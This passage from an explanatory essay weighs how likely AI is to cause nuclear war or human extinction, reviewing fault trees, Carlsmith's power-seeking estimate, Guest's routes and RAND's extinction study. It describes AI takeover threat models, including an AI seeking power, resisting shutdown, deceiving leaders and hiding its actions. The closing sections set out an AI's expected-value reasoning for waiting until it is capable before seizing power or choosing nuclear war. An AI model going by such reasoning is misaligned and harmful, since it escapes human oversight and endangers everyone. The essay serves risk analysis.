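| The AI does not make its own goals safe | 1, if the objective stays fixed |
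| Nothing deters the AI from acting on its goals | 3 (it gains from power and from staying in operation) |

Barrett and Baum's fault tree matches the planner only loosely. It covers only half of premise 5, because the AI in the tree has to win its power, whereas a government could simply give the planner launch authority. Barrett and Baum also deliberately left out other kinds of AI catastrophe, so a low probability for the catastrophe in their tree would not mean that the planner was safe.

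The lower part of the tree lists ways the AI's goals could end up unsafe. Nobody may try to make them safe, the theory may be wrong, programmers may implement it badly, or an adversary may interfere. The planner is an example of wrong theory, because its code does exactly what the programmers specified.

Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities, and in some places they were unsure whether to use an AND gate or an OR gate. For example, designers might give an AI safe goals, make its goals stable, keep it open to further training, or take some other measure before it starts to improve itself. If any one of these four measures is enough to keep the AI safe, it becomes unsafe only when all four fail. If all four are needed, a single failure makes it unsafe. If each measure has an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance of an unsafe AI is about 6% in the first case and 94% in the second.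 Careful estimates for each measure are therefore not much use until someone works out how the measures combine.

The model also connects the failures to measures that might prevent them, such as review boards for risky research. But because it has no numbers, readers can't use it to tell which measure would reduce the risk most. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* similarly argues that analyses of catastrophic AI risk in general are hard to use for setting priorities or deciding how much risk to accept.

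### Carlsmith's estimate

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power | 65% |
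| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build such AI so that it won't seek power in unintended ways than to build AI that will, but still looks attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

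The product of the six probabilities is about 5%. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. In November 2025, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote that the technology that companies like Anthropic were building had a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. That estimate has no 2070 deadline and isn't limited to these six steps, so it is not a direct update of the 5%.

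Carlsmith advised readers to treat his numbers as very tentative. When he tried low and high values for each step, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own best guess varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also noted that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes the view that people who forecast doom are "just giving you their gut feeling".

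Even a reliable version of this estimate would not give the probability that the planner launches nuclear weapons. None of its steps involves launching them, and the planner could do so without seeking power. An AI could also take power from humanity without launching any.

### How the premises combine

The same multiplication applies to the planner, here with invented numbers. The planner satisfies premise 1 by construction. If the other five premises are independent and each has a probability of 0.5, the chance that all five hold is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

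But they are probably not independent. For instance, a planner that improves faster than people can check it would also be better at getting past access controls. Suppose there is a 50% chance that advanced AI turns out to be hard to control. If it does, each premise has a probability of 0.8, and if it doesn't, each has a probability of 0.2. Each premise still has an overall probability of 0.5, but the chance that all five hold is now

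0.5 × 0.8⁵ + 0.5 × 0.2⁵ ≈ 16%.

| Illustrative assumption | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Five independent premises at 0.5 each | 3% |
| Five premises at 0.5 each that depend on how hard AI is to control | 16% |
| Five premises at 0.5 each that are all true or all false together | 50% |
| Four independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 3% chance | 12% |

Correlation between the premises can also reduce the risk. If the planner resisted shutdown during a test, a frightened government might take away its launch authority, so evidence for premise 3 would make premise 5 less likely. Carlsmith expects such warnings and thinks people might respond to them. He notes that accidents at nuclear power stations led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power.

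Carlsmith's method can account for correlation between steps, because each probability is conditional on the earlier ones, but it is hard to imagine that four alarming things have already happened and then judge the fifth. Splitting an argument into many steps can also make the estimate too low. A forecaster who never goes above 90% for any step will give a ten-step argument at most a 35% chance, even if every step is nearly certain. Carlsmith checked for this by reducing his argument to three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The check is weak because he had tried to keep the two versions consistent.

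A chain of premises also leaves out other routes to the same result, such as the one in the weaker version of the argument, which needs no self-improvement. Suppose there is a 5% chance that some government gives launch authority to a badly specified planner, and a 50% chance that such a planner eventually launches an unjustified strike. This route then has a 2.5% chance and raises the total from about 3% to about 5.5%, if the routes are independent. If Singer is right that governments are unlikely to delegate, this route adds almost nothing.

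### Nuclear war without self-improving AI

Oliver Guest's *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war* (Rethink Priorities, 2023) estimates that AI with a limited range of skills makes nuclear war over the next 30 years about 30% more likely than it would otherwise be. This is a relative increase, so a 10% chance would become 13%. The estimate assumes that no transformative AI arrives in that time, so it doesn't cover most versions of the self-improving planner.

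He divided the added risk among four routes. The last column applies his figures to an invented starting risk of 10%.

| Route | Share of the added risk | Percentage points added |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes it harder for a country to retaliate after a first strike | 45% | 1.35 |
| Governments delegate launch decisions to AI | 30% | 0.9 |
| AI degrades the information that leaders rely on | 20% | 0.6 |
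| Incidents with autonomous conventional weapons, or the shift in military power they cause, lead to nuclear use | 5% | 0.15 |

In the first route, people make the decision, but their reasoning resembles the planner's on a quiet day. If AI can find submarines or mobile missiles, leaders may think that a first strike would disarm the enemy, or fear that the enemy thinks so. They may strike even if they are wrong. Guest was sceptical about parts of this route. Missiles in silos don't depend on hiding, and the United States could supposedly track Soviet submarines for much of the Cold War, yet this didn't lead to a nuclear strike.

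Delegation covers both an AI that runs a country's whole nuclear command and a submarine or bomber that can launch by itself. In both cases, Guest describes the danger as an AI that fails in a situation its training didn't cover, rather than one with a bad objective. He also doubts that governments would delegate. Rivals would struggle to verify that a country had delegated, so a government that wanted to look more threatening could bluff instead.

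These estimates are weak evidence. Rethink Priorities describes the work as a blog post that Guest wrote quickly, based mostly on reading he did in early 2022, and his numbers are personal judgments made without a formal model. They are still useful for comparison, because they show that he thinks most of the added risk comes from scenarios in which people decide to launch.

*AI takeoff and nuclear war* describes how rapid AI progress could cause a nuclear war without any AI choosing it or controlling a weapon. If a country expects new technology to let a rival carry out a successful first strike, it may have a reason to start a war before the technology is ready.

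### From one launch to a full exchange

The size of the catastrophe depends on what happens after the first launch. Analysts can study this with an event tree, which starts from one event and branches depending on whether each later safeguard works. Suppose a single unauthorised missile hits a city, the attacked country has a 40% chance of retaliating with nuclear weapons, and a quarter of those exchanges grow into a full-scale war. A full-scale war would follow 10% of such launches. These numbers are invented, and the real probabilities would depend heavily on whether the leaders could speak to each other and believed that the launch was a mistake.

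Even a war that stopped after one nuclear missile would be among the worst disasters in history. The Hiroshima bomb killed roughly 100,000 people, and many modern warheads are several times more powerful.

In a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia, the explosions, fires and fallout could kill hundreds of millions of people. Many more might starve, because smoke from burning cities could rise high enough to block sunlight for years and ruin harvests, an effect called nuclear winter. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that famine could kill more than 5 billion people after such a war, and more than 2 billion after a war between India and Pakistan.

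Scientists disagree about how much smoke would rise that high. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires from a limited nuclear war between India and Pakistan and found much smaller effects on the climate. Their result doesn't settle what would happen after a full-scale nuclear war.

### Could AI cause human extinction?

Even the higher estimate leaves billions of survivors. In May 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of whether AI could kill everyone. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, described the work in a Scientific American article, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove this. They did not study whether an AI would try to cause extinction,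 only whether it could succeed.

A RAND team looked at three ways AI might bring about nuclear war, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). A government could put AI into the decision process, AI could deceive leaders or feed them false technical data, or it could take control of weapons without authority. The team found "no plausible way" for AI to cause extinction by any of them.

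According to Vermeer, an AI that launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave enough survivors to rebuild the population. People are too spread out for the explosions to reach everyone, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all farmland. Even if the AI targeted the places with the most fuel to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

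The team was less reassuring about pathogens and greenhouse gases. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. A combination of engineered pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would still need to reach communities that had isolated themselves. A few hundred megatons of certain greenhouse gases, less than the mass of plastic people produce each year, could make the planet uninhabitable.

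In all three scenarios, the AI would need four things:

- an objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems involved, such as missiles or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

The planner has the second and perhaps the third. Causing extinction is not its objective, so by RAND's account it could kill a large part of humanity without being an extinction threat.

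This conclusion is strongest for nuclear weapons used alone. According to the RAND report, as quoted by The Sociable, an engineered disease might not need to be as lethal if someone also launched nuclear weapons at the surviving population centres. A small population that survived one catastrophe would be more vulnerable to any further catastrophe.

### Losing control without extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns about threats to humanity, replied to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It objected that conquerors rarely kill everyone. In May 1940 the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. It argued that an AI could take control after killing a similarly small share of the world's population, and could then cause extinction by any method and at any speed.

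The reply is right that RAND used a stricter standard than many people who worry about AI have in mind, but its example of the Dutch surrender is less convincing. The Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded and could occupy the country, and an AI would need people or robots to do the same. The occupation ended after five years because allies outside the country defeated Germany. If an AI controlled the whole world, there would be no outside allies, so the loss of control could be permanent, but control of the whole world would also be much harder to achieve.

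Whether permanent loss of control counts as a catastrophe in itself depends on values as well as facts. Carlsmith gave a 95% probability that losing control against people's wishes would be an existential catastrophe. Barrett and Baum assumed in their model that losing control would not be a catastrophe in itself, and counted only what the superintelligence did afterward. Two analysts could therefore agree about everything an AI would do and still give very different probabilities of catastrophe.

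Today's AI systems probably could not cause such a catastrophe. Axios reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged them incapable of causing humanity to lose control, though that judgement could go out of date quickly. To become capable of it, they would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

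### Would a capable AI use nuclear weapons?

An AI that wanted lasting power would have good reasons to avoid nuclear war, because it would need electricity, data centres and chip factories, which people run. According to The Sociable, RAND concluded that the infrastructure AI depends on would almost certainly shut down if enough people died. Carlsmith writes that an AI could gain power mainly by peaceful means, such as selling valuable goods and services.

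He also lists reasons an AI might have less to fear from a war than people do. It could keep copies of itself in many places, and it might have no "return address" for an enemy to retaliate against. These advantages would matter much more to an AI that had robots to repair its power stations.

Turchin and Denkenberger's view that an AI is most violent before it becomes superintelligent has some logic to it. Suppose an AI values control of an intact world at 1, control of a ruined one at 0.4, and failure at 0. A highly capable AI might have a 90% chance of taking over by patient, peaceful means. That plan is worth 0.9 to it, while a nuclear war is worth at most 0.4, even if the AI is sure to win. A less capable AI might have a 10% chance of succeeding peacefully and a 50% chance of succeeding through a nuclear war. The peaceful plan is worth 0.1 to it and the war 0.2, so it would choose war.

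The less capable AI could also wait. Carlsmith points out that an AI with long-term goals may behave well long after people start using it, because seizing power too early risks discovery. If it has a 30% chance of surviving until it is highly capable, waiting is worth 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, which is better than war. But waiting is worth nothing if it learns that its owners will replace it tomorrow.

An early AI also depends more on people than a later one. If it couldn't keep its own computers running after a war, a ruined world would be worth much less than 0.4 to it. If that value fell below 0.2, the nuclear plan would be worse for the AI than even the 10% chance of succeeding peacefully. The argument that an early AI would turn violent therefore requires an AI that is desperate enough to use nuclear weapons, has access to them, and can survive the results. That combination seems unlikely unless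 its owners had given it both the weapons and a protected power supply.

None of this would restrain the planner, because a military bunker with backup generators could easily keep it running for its 24 hours. If the power stations, chip factories and the people who maintain them were gone the following week, that would not count as a loss under its objective.
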